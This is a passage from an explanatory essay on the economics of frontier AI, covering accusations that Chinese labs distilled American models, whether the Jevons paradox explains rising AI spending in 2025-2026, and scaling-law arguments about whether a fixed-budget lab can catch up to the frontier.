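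The agencies' advisory is weakest on this point. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them did not exist when DeepSeek released the originals. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the advisory gives, which ends in mid-2025. These models may have helped DeepSeek with later versions of V3 and R1, but DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original versions, which were the ones that drew so much attention. The list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that anyone can download for free.

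Distillation is also a poor explanation for V3's low training cost. V3 was cheap to train mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design, and learning from a teacher model's answers doesn't change how many FLOP each token takes. Distillation could have made V3 better for the same money, but V3 already beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks before post-training, the stage in which a lab would normally use a teacher's answers. Any earlier benefit would have come from AI-written web pages, which Meta crawled too.

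The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are few by the standards of pretraining. If each was as long as an average example in R1's training set, about 5,400 tokens, they came to 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.005% of the text used to pretrain V3. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 price for the output of its mid-sized models, DeepSeek would have paid about $12,000. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $12 million. A small number of exchanges can still matter, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. Including the price of the data would barely change DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, which also omits a large cost, the money Anthropic spent building Claude.

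To measure what distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and no accuser or accused company has published such a test. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. SCSP writes that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains.

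### Can a follower stay at the frontier?

Suppose the accusers are right and cheap models owe a lot to distillation. The case against the low-capital view then runs as follows:

1. A distilled model is cheap because another company has already paid for the teacher.
2. The student usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher.
3. The student's developer has to wait until a leader releases the teacher.
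4. A lab that relies on distillation can therefore reach a past frontier level for little money, but it can't stay at the frontier, and if the leaders stopped spending it would soon have nothing new to learn from.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax illustrates the third step. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An April 2026 White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the second step. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios found that the copies lack the full capabilities of American models but sell for less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also wrote that they appear to match American models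 at a fraction of the cost, and buyers may well care more about that apparent match than about the missing capabilities.

The second step does not always hold, because a developer can distill first and then surpass the teacher with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this with its own models. It started R1's training with solutions from R1-Zero, and the finished R1 slightly beat R1-Zero on AIME. Distillation can give a lab a cheap head start, but the lab has to pay for the remaining training itself, and that training became more expensive as the leading labs scaled up reinforcement learning.

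The distillation argument also concerns what the whole industry has to spend, whereas the capital-requirement argument concerns what a single lab has to raise. A follower does not need to pay for training the teacher models as long as someone else does. If a safety-focused lab could do its work on models a few months behind the frontier, it could rely on the leaders for as long as they kept funding and releasing new models.

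### Leaders borrow too

If DeepSeek's achievement doesn't count because it depended on other people's spending, other labs' achievements may not count either. OpenAI and Anthropic built their companies on the transformer, which Google researchers invented. All the leading labs train on web pages that other people wrote, and they could read DeepSeek's papers for free. DeepSeek took most of V3's methods from other groups' papers, which is not generally considered cheating.

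A published method spares a lab some experiments, but the lab still has to pay for its own training run and can then end up ahead of the inventor. Distillation, by contrast, replaces part of the training itself with a teacher model's answers, and the lab needs a better teacher for each new generation of its own model. If labs stopped publishing, the leaders would have to run more experiments. A lab that relied on distillation would have to learn to train without a teacher if other labs stopped selling access to their models.

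DeepSeek had arguably learned that already. R1-Zero had no teacher model during its reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek could not have copied o1's hidden chain of thought from OpenAI's interface. One objection is that the training data for V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was built on, included a lot of worked reasoning from the web, as DeepSeek acknowledges, and some of it may have come from other AI models. To test this, DeepSeek used the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. It also improved greatly, and overtook GPT-4o in competition mathematics. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without a reasoning model to copy. But it still requires a strong base model, and R1-Zero's cost $5.6 million to train.

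A lab that does want a teacher no longer has to break anyone's terms of service. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that explicitly allows distillation. At R1's launch price of $2.20 per million output tokens, generating a set of examples as large as the one DeepSeek used to train its own students would have cost about $9,500. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's for a second version of their model, s1.1, which did better than the first. Anyone can download an open-weight teacher, so developers can also train on its full output probabilities, which companies that sell closed models mostly withhold.

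Teacher models that can legally be distilled make it cheaper and safer for a small lab to follow the leaders, but they may not make the lab any less dependent on them. If the agencies are right about Moonshot and Alibaba, some of the best open-weight teachers were themselves distilled from Claude and GPT, and a charity that distills those teachers still depends indirectly on American training budgets. A lab can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but the model's developer can decide not to release the next one.

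## 2025 and 2026: why spending rose after training became cheaper

Spending rose in 2025, although investors had sold Nvidia's shares that January for fear that AI companies would need fewer chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put about $410 billion that year into capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips inside them, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned roughly $740 billion for 2026. Many people in the industry explained the increase with the Jevons paradox, an argument from 1865 that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned.

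### Jevons and coal

William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would use up Britain's coal faster, though some Victorian writers hoped they would make it last longer. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and coal consumption soared. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes Jevons calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically lowers consumption.

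According to Missemer (2012), people now remember the book mainly as the origin of the rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. In the extreme case, called the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the saving, so total use rises.

The condition for this depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, set out the simplest version, in which competition passes every cost saving on to customers. If demand at price p is D(p) = k × p^(−ε), where k is a constant, then total spending is

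p × D(p) = k × p^(1−ε)

When the price falls, spending rises if ε is greater than 1 and falls if ε is less than 1. Suppose a company sells a billion tokens a day at $10 per million, and a new method then cuts both the compute per token and the price tenfold:

| | Tokens a day | Price per million | Spending a day | Compute used | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 billion | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | – |
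| Use grows fivefold | 5 billion | $1 | $5,000 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Use grows thirtyfold | 30 billion | $1 | $30,000 | 300 | 1.48 |

If the price of AI and the number of chips needed for a given amount of use both fell tenfold, and use grew fivefold, customers would spend half as much and the company would need half as many chips. A Jevons effect would require use to grow more than tenfold. Reports that people are using far more AI therefore don't establish a Jevons effect unless they also show how far the price fell.

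### Nadella's reply to the crash

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) notes that he linked to the Wikipedia article on the paradox. Bank of America's analysts made the same argument to clients the next day. Nadella had a good reason to reassure people, because Microsoft was about to report its quarterly results and Fortune (2025) wrote that he would probably have to explain what DeepSeek meant for the company's AI spending.

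Epoch AI agreed with Nadella that spending would rise but thought the analogy was a poor reason to believe it. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency gains reduce consumption, because the extra use they encourage is smaller than the saving. The effect also varies by market. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, whereas better fuel economy has mostly saved drivers money.

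As computing became cheaper, spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of the economy. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since someone who already has a phone has little use for a second. It expects AI to avoid saturation if it can replace human labor, because wages make up about 60% of GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, Epoch would expect efficiency gains to reduce spending once nearly everyone had one.

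### More users or better models

Epoch AI gives two reasons for rising spending, which people who cite Jevons often treat as one. First, cheaper AI attracts more use, so the total cost of serving users can rise even as each answer gets cheaper. Second, labs put efficiency gains into stronger models instead of saving the money, as Amodei also argued in his essay on DeepSeek.

Only reinvestment in stronger models directly raises the cost of staying at the frontier. Growing demand for AI raises serving costs only for labs that have customers, and more traffic to ChatGPT does not make the next frontier model harder to train.

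Reinvestment works differently because labs compete on quality. As a simplification, suppose that a model's quality depends on effective compute, E = e × B, where B is the training budget and e is how much a dollar achieves with current methods. If a published method triples e for everyone, then for any two labs

E₁ / E₂ = (e × B₁) / (e × B₂) = B₁ / B₂

If two labs use the same cheaper method, the one with half its rival's budget still has half its rival's effective compute, although both can now train much better models. If the smaller lab saves two thirds of its budget while its rival keeps spending in full, it drops from half of the rival's effective compute to a sixth. A secret method would give the lab that found it an advantage until others caught up.

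This race does not depend on the Jevons condition. Even if customers' total spending on AI were fixed, each lab would want a larger share of it and so would have a reason to keep its training budget up. The analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026) that the large technology companies were in "a game of leapfrog".

How much labs gain from reinvesting depends on which method made training cheaper. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's latent attention, shared experts and way of balancing experts to improve even the largest models. A leading lab that adopted them could expect better results than planned from its next large training run, making the run a better investment. Distillation doesn't give a leading lab this reason to spend more.

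Labs also need compute to find new methods. Barnett's count suggested that most innovations took little compute to discover, but a University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers had to develop and test the largest advances at large scale. If so, a lab that cuts its budget after an efficiency gain reduces its chance of finding the next large advance.

Customer demand gives labs a reason to reinvest, up to a point. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, stayed fairly stable during 2025 because they moved to better models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured quality but handled only a minority of the tokens. However, most tokens went to models somewhat below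 the frontier, which means many customers did not think the best model was worth its price.

### Has cheaper AI raised the total bill?

The price of using a model has fallen enough to test Nadella's prediction. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that comparable or better models cost $0.10 by early 2026, a 600-fold drop. It also finds that the decline sped up in May 2024, when DeepSeek started a price war.

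*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the most favorable evidence, which comes from consultants at Bain. They found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450%, so spending would have risen to 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 times its earlier level. If the lower price caused all the growth in consumption, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above the threshold of 1. But models also became much more capable that year, and customers would have bought more even at the old price. Bain's analysts attributed part of the growth to agents that take on more complex tasks and use more tokens on each.

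Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, also saw a Jevons effect. Rogelberg reports that Slok cited an index from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks AI prices, as showing that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But Citadel Securities describes Silicon Data's LLM Expenditure Index as measuring the price and mix of tokens. If Slok used that index, its doubling meant that customers had switched to more expensive models, which could happen without total spending rising.

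Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing how many tokens different hosts of the same open-weight model sold on the same day at different prices, which kept the model's quality constant. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. That gives a rough 95% range of 0.7 to 1.5, which includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold above which lower prices raise total spending. The estimate also overstates the whole market's response, because much of a host's extra business comes from other hosts. The researchers concluded that a short-run Jevons effect was unlikely, but they left the long run open, since companies may take years to reorganize their work around cheaper AI.

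A price cut in the summer of 2026 comes close to the worked example. OpenAI reduced the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. A temporary discount on OpenRouter brought Luna's total price cut to 90%, and OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use before and during the discount:

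| Model | Price during most of the discount | Use | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% of the original | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times |
| Terra (mid-range) | 40% of the original | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Sol (strongest, no discount) | 100% | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times |

Customers therefore probably spent more on Luna at a tenth of the price. But Luna and Terra were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use might have grown anyway. Their combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose elevenfold, from 0.7% to 7.8%, nearly as fast as their use grew, so total use of the marketplace can't have grown much. Most of the gain must have come at the expense of other models. Demand for one model can be very sensitive to price even if demand for AI as a whole isn't.

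At about the same time, spending weakened among companies that use AI heavily. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price its American customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. In August, the top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. Some companies had started steering employees towards mid-range models. One month's figures don't establish a trend, but these customers responded to cheaper AI partly by saving money.

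Even the venture capital firm a16z, which would profit from a Jevons effect, was not certain that lower prices are what drives paid demand. Its article *Jevons or Bust* says "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell." Total use has clearly grown, but it is unclear how much of the growth comes from lower prices and how much from better models.

### The money committed by late 2026

The technology companies are spending as though demand will keep growing quickly for years. In October 2026, Fortune put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) gives a similar expected total for the four companies, $745 billion, and says they had already spent $1.1 trillion since 2023.

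Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have yet to begin, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total is not directly comparable with a year's capital spending, because the companies will pay it over very different periods. It also includes some purchases unrelated to data centers.

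These sums also do not measure the cost of building a frontier model, because the companies will use much of the computing to serve their own customers or rent it to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A Jevons effect, or a bet on one?

Spending rose after efficiency improved, but this is a Jevons effect only if the improvement caused the rise. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training had been rising steeply for years before R1. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. That growth shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show how much companies would have spent without the improvements. Better models, competition and rising expectations could also have increased spending.

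It is also hard to interpret the build-out as a response to demand, because companies order data centers years before they know how many customers will use them. Jevons, by contrast, observed coal that people had already burned. Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025) described investors that March as making hundred-billion-dollar bets on unproven demand for AI. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the expansion to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. By July 2026, Jassy was saying that even $220 billion a year would leave Amazon short of capacity (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*, 2026). That is good evidence of strong demand at current prices, but those prices may not cover the cost of the new data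 centers, and Jassy had an incentive to justify the spending to shareholders.

The companies are running short of their own cash. Meta's free cash flow, the money left over after operating costs and capital spending, fell 91% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. By October, it was negative at Meta and Alphabet. Oracle's was already negative, and the company did not expect it to turn positive until 2028. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that shareholders' complaint was "you're investing all our money". Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that seven large companies had $770 billion in debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets, plus about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not yet appear there.

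Smaller companies have taken on more risk. Some borrowed to build data centers before they had tenants, and Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considered up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices fell too far. Price cuts could therefore bankrupt some of the companies that borrowed to meet the extra demand those cuts are supposed to create (the Jevons effect).

Overbuilding is therefore a real possibility. Bain estimated that the industry would need about $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030 to pay for its data centers, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. If they are right, the industry has made a costly overestimate of demand, and its spending in 2025 and 2026 reflects what investors believed about AI but provides very little evidence of how customers respond to lower prices.

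### A lab that declines to join

A lab that does research and sells nothing can avoid much of this spending. It needs no data centers to serve millions of users, and falling token prices make it cheaper to run experiments on other companies' models. The Jevons effect does not mean that a particular lab must increase its budget, just as a Victorian factory owner with a more efficient engine could have bought less coal.

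The cost of staying at the frontier, by contrast, depends on how much rivals spend. A lab that keeps its spending flat while rivals increase theirs will improve every year but still fall behind, unless it finds efficiency gains that they can't copy. The cost would be lower if all the leading labs held back together, because of an agreement, a law or a loss of investor confidence, but not if only one did.

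The build-out also affects what the lab pays to rent chips. As long as even Amazon is short of capacity, a small customer may struggle to rent a large cluster at a good price. If the companies have built too much, their creditors will want tenants for the idle data centers, and a lab that saved its money could rent them cheaply. It would gain on its rivals only if they could no longer afford to do the same.

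## 2025 and 2026: can a small fixed budget catch up in theory?

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how far a lab with a flat budget falls behind rivals that keep raising theirs, and whether it ever catches up. In July 2025, three researchers at MIT concluded that even models from developers with tiny budgets would eventually come close to the best models. A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues found that whether this happens depends on how one measures capability.

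### One saving, two effects

A year before DeepSeek released V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the basic argument. They combined cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one function, f, which turns the money a developer invests in training compute, i, into the performance of its model, p:

p = f(i)

As f improves, the price of any given performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvement also lets developers with any budget, including the largest, train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

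Their main example has three developers with different fixed budgets: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. A model gains a useful ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a threshold.

1. At the start, none of the three can afford a model with Capability X.
2. After one round of efficiency gains, the large company can.
3. After a second round, the smaller company can too.
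4. After a third, so can the individual. By then the large company's model is far beyond the threshold.

So an ability can spread to everyone while the leader stays as far ahead as ever. The order in which companies gain an ability also matters for safety research, because Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders. The smaller company in the example could then study such an ability in its own model only after the leader had built a model with it.

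The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the efficiency gains at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the leaders increase their budgets and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. But some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets others use those models without paying to train them.

Pilz and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader's advantage disappears. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, which left almost no room for a larger budget to improve the results. When a task has a ceiling like this, the leader reaches it first and the others gradually catch up. A small lab's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether general capability also has a ceiling.

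### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a small fixed budget can catch up in one important sense. The closer a language model's loss gets to its floor, the less another dollar of training can lower it.

They compare two developers that both start with $1,000 training runs. One spends $1,000 every time, and the other multiplies its budget each year. For the loss they use a published scaling law, in which 1.7 is the floor:

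L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Three growth factors drive the comparison:

- Hardware performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, for both developers.
- Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, also for both. This is the eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024.
- Investment grows 3.57-fold a year, for the leader only. Gundlach and colleagues get this by dividing the growth in the largest training runs, fivefold a year, by the growth in hardware performance.

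Effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year for the fixed-budget developer, and by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times for the leader. If C₀ is the compute that both start with, the difference in loss after t years is

gap(t) = 1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap is zero at first, grows, and then shrinks. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

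t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

The ratio of the two inner logarithms is 2.64 / 1.37 = 1.93, and its logarithm is 0.66. The denominator is 0.155 × 1.27 = 0.197. So the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. At the 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP, and the numbers run as follows:

| Year | Leader's budget | Fixed budget: loss above floor | Leader: loss above floor | Gap |
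|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.423 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

In the early years, the leader's extra money buys large improvements. Later the leader is close to the floor and has little left to gain, while the fixed-budget developer keeps improving as hardware and algorithms get better. By year ten, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the fixed-budget developer, but its advantage is less than half its peak.

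The last row is unrealistic, since $110 trillion is roughly the world's annual output and the leader's spending growth would have to slow long before then. But when Gundlach and colleagues slowed or stopped the growth after five years, it made little difference to the leader's advantage. The exponent matters more. With the value of 0.057 from an older scaling law, the formula puts the peak at about nine years instead of 3.3.

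The fixed-budget developer can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After t years, it has the effective compute that the leader had after (ln 3.92 / ln 14) × t, or 0.52t, years. In year 10 it is where the leader was in year 5.2, a lag of 4.8 years, and by year 20 the lag has grown to 9.6 years.

The same arithmetic applies to larger budgets. Suppose a charity had matched GPT-4's training budget in March 2023 and spent the same amount on each new model since. At these growth rates, the gap in loss between its models and the frontier would have peaked around July 2026. Its model at that point would still have been behind the frontier, but about as good as the best model of December 2024, which may be good enough for a lot of research.

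### What a small difference in loss means

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the gap by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. An observer who sees the probabilities both models give to each token, and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, needs about 2.65 / gap tokens. That is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and about 220 in year 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but even in year 20, when the two budgets differ by a factor of over 100 billion, the observer needs less than a page of text.

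They also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found the same rise and fall. The leader's advantage lasted longer when a model had to get several answers right in a row, which hints that long tasks might behave differently from short ones.

Gundlach and colleagues' data on real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best at any price by 2025. But those are prices for using a model, and a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap to the best models looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. In the price comparison, the gap was widest in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't fit their predictions for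 training.

They expect the gap to close much faster for someone who only wants to run models. They estimate that the effective size of the model a user can afford at a fixed price per token grows about ninefold a year. Before long, that user can afford the best model, provided its developer makes it available.

The biggest weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is that it uses loss to stand for capability. They are unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no human text contains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both started from V3-Base, so their pretraining loss is the same, yet R1 solved about twice as many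 of the AIME 2024 problems.

### Percentages converge, task lengths don't

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, revised the argument a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). They worked out under which measures a fixed-budget developer would catch up, instead of assuming that loss is the right measure.

Let P(C) be a model's performance on some measure when its effective compute is C. Let effective compute grow by a factor of a each year for the fixed-budget developer and by a larger factor, b, for the leader. They call a measure "meek" if, for every b > a > 1 and every starting point C₀,

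P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

If the gap doesn't vanish, they call the measure "mighty". They proved two results for measures that change smoothly and never get worse with more compute:

- If P has an upper bound, the gap always closes, because both developers climb towards the same ceiling.
- If P has no upper bound, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C. (This also requires that P's growth relative to log log C eventually settles into a steady direction.)

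The expression log log C comes from taking logarithms of the two amounts of compute twice. After many years, the first logarithms are roughly t × log b and t × log a, and the difference between them keeps growing. The difference between the second logarithms settles at the constant log(log b / log a). So on a measure that grows exactly like log log C, the fixed-budget developer stays the same distance behind forever.

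Log log C grows very slowly. Raising compute a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises it only from 3.83 to 4.09. An unbounded measure has to grow even more slowly for the gap to close, and it is hard to think of one that anyone would care about. In practice, then, whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

The same ability can often be measured either way. In chess, a win rate against people can't exceed 100%, but playing strength may have no limit. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computing budget is useless for beating people, though it may still be decisive for beating the strongest chess program.

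AI agents are a more important example. Suppose a task takes n steps and a model has a small chance ε of ruining it at each one. The model finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task it can finish with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, and it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Cut the error rate to 0.1%, and its score on the ten-step task rises to 99%, close to the maximum. The length it can manage half the time rises to 693 steps, and another tenfold cut would raise it tenfold again.

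METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks in the time they take a human, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Fogelson and colleagues took METR's estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. They then imagined a leader and a fixed-budget developer that both had a model like GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these values:

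| Years after GPT-4 | Task length at 50% success: leader | Task length at 50% success: fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task: leader | Success on a one-hour task: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

The gap on the one-hour task shrinks from more than 30 percentage points to less than 3, while the gap in task length grows from under three hours to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. Both columns describe the same two models, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the fixed-budget developer is catching up. Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylized estimates rather than forecasts.

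Task length is the better measure for judging whether a little capital is enough to stay at the frontier year after year, because developers and customers move on to longer tasks as soon as models can do one-hour tasks reliably. A score on a fixed test is a good measure for the more modest claim that a little capital is enough to reach a past frontier level.

Safety research needs both. To study how a model could automate a phishing campaign, for example, a lab needs a model above some capability threshold, and a fixed budget will eventually buy one. How much better the leaders' models are at phishing by then may not matter. But a lab that wants to find new dangers before the public meets them has to get there early, and matching the leader's scores in the long run doesn't help with that. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about winner-take-all contests, which the leader wins even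 if its advantage is tiny.

Their theorems also cover only the long run. On a bounded measure, the gap can widen for years before it closes, and they give no general estimate of how long that takes. If the leader's compute grew as a power of time rather than exponentially, the gap would close on the same measures, but it would take longer.

### How fast yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

How long a small lab has to wait depends mostly on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. Suppose it falls by a factor of r each year, and the lab's training budget is a fraction s of the leader's. The lab can afford to match the leader's current model after

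wait = ln(1/s) / ln(r)

years. Estimates of r differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends, since models soon score close to 100% on them. So the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

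capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained those with the same methods. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times less compute.

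This whole analysis depends on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two generations of Llama imply savings of four- to fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. If we also allow for statistical error, the range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a simpler analysis from the institute where Barnett works, gives much higher numbers. For a given level of capability, it fits a line through the models that each reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages across capability levels.

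The method is sensitive to which model reaches a capability level first. If that model used far more compute than it needed, the next one makes progress look very fast. Grok 3, for example, was the first model in the data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, although no one had invented a much better algorithm in that week. Leaving out two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the higher estimate from 57 to 44 and left the lower one at 16, so a critic who had blamed them for most of the result conceded that they were not the main cause. At one capability level, though, the method gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI cited as a reason to distrust it. V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B has the same weakness, because part of it came from how much compute Meta's design used.

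The next table shows what each estimate would mean for a lab with 1% of the leader's training budget, if hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 3.4 years |
| Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| Catch-up, lower estimate | 16-fold | 1.5 years |
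| Catch-up, higher estimate | 60-fold | 1.0 year |

The catch-up rates apply best to followers, because they include gains from everything a follower can use, such as distillation from stronger models. They would therefore probably fall if the leaders stopped releasing models to learn from. They are a weaker guide to how fast the leaders can improve without more compute.

The lab's wait depends on its share of the leader's budget, not on the dollar amount. If the lab's spending stays fixed while the leader's grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the lab's share falls from 1% to 0.01% in a little over five years and its wait doubles. To stay the same distance behind, the lab has to increase its spending as fast as the leader does. One percent of a $1 billion training run is $10 million, which many donors could pay. After three years at the same growth rate, 1% would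 be $138 million, about as much as OpenAI ever raised in cash donations for its nonprofit.

So even a follower willing to stay a year or two behind needs more money each year. But it can start with much less than the leader spends, and it may have many years before the amounts become too large for donors.

### Savings that need a large budget

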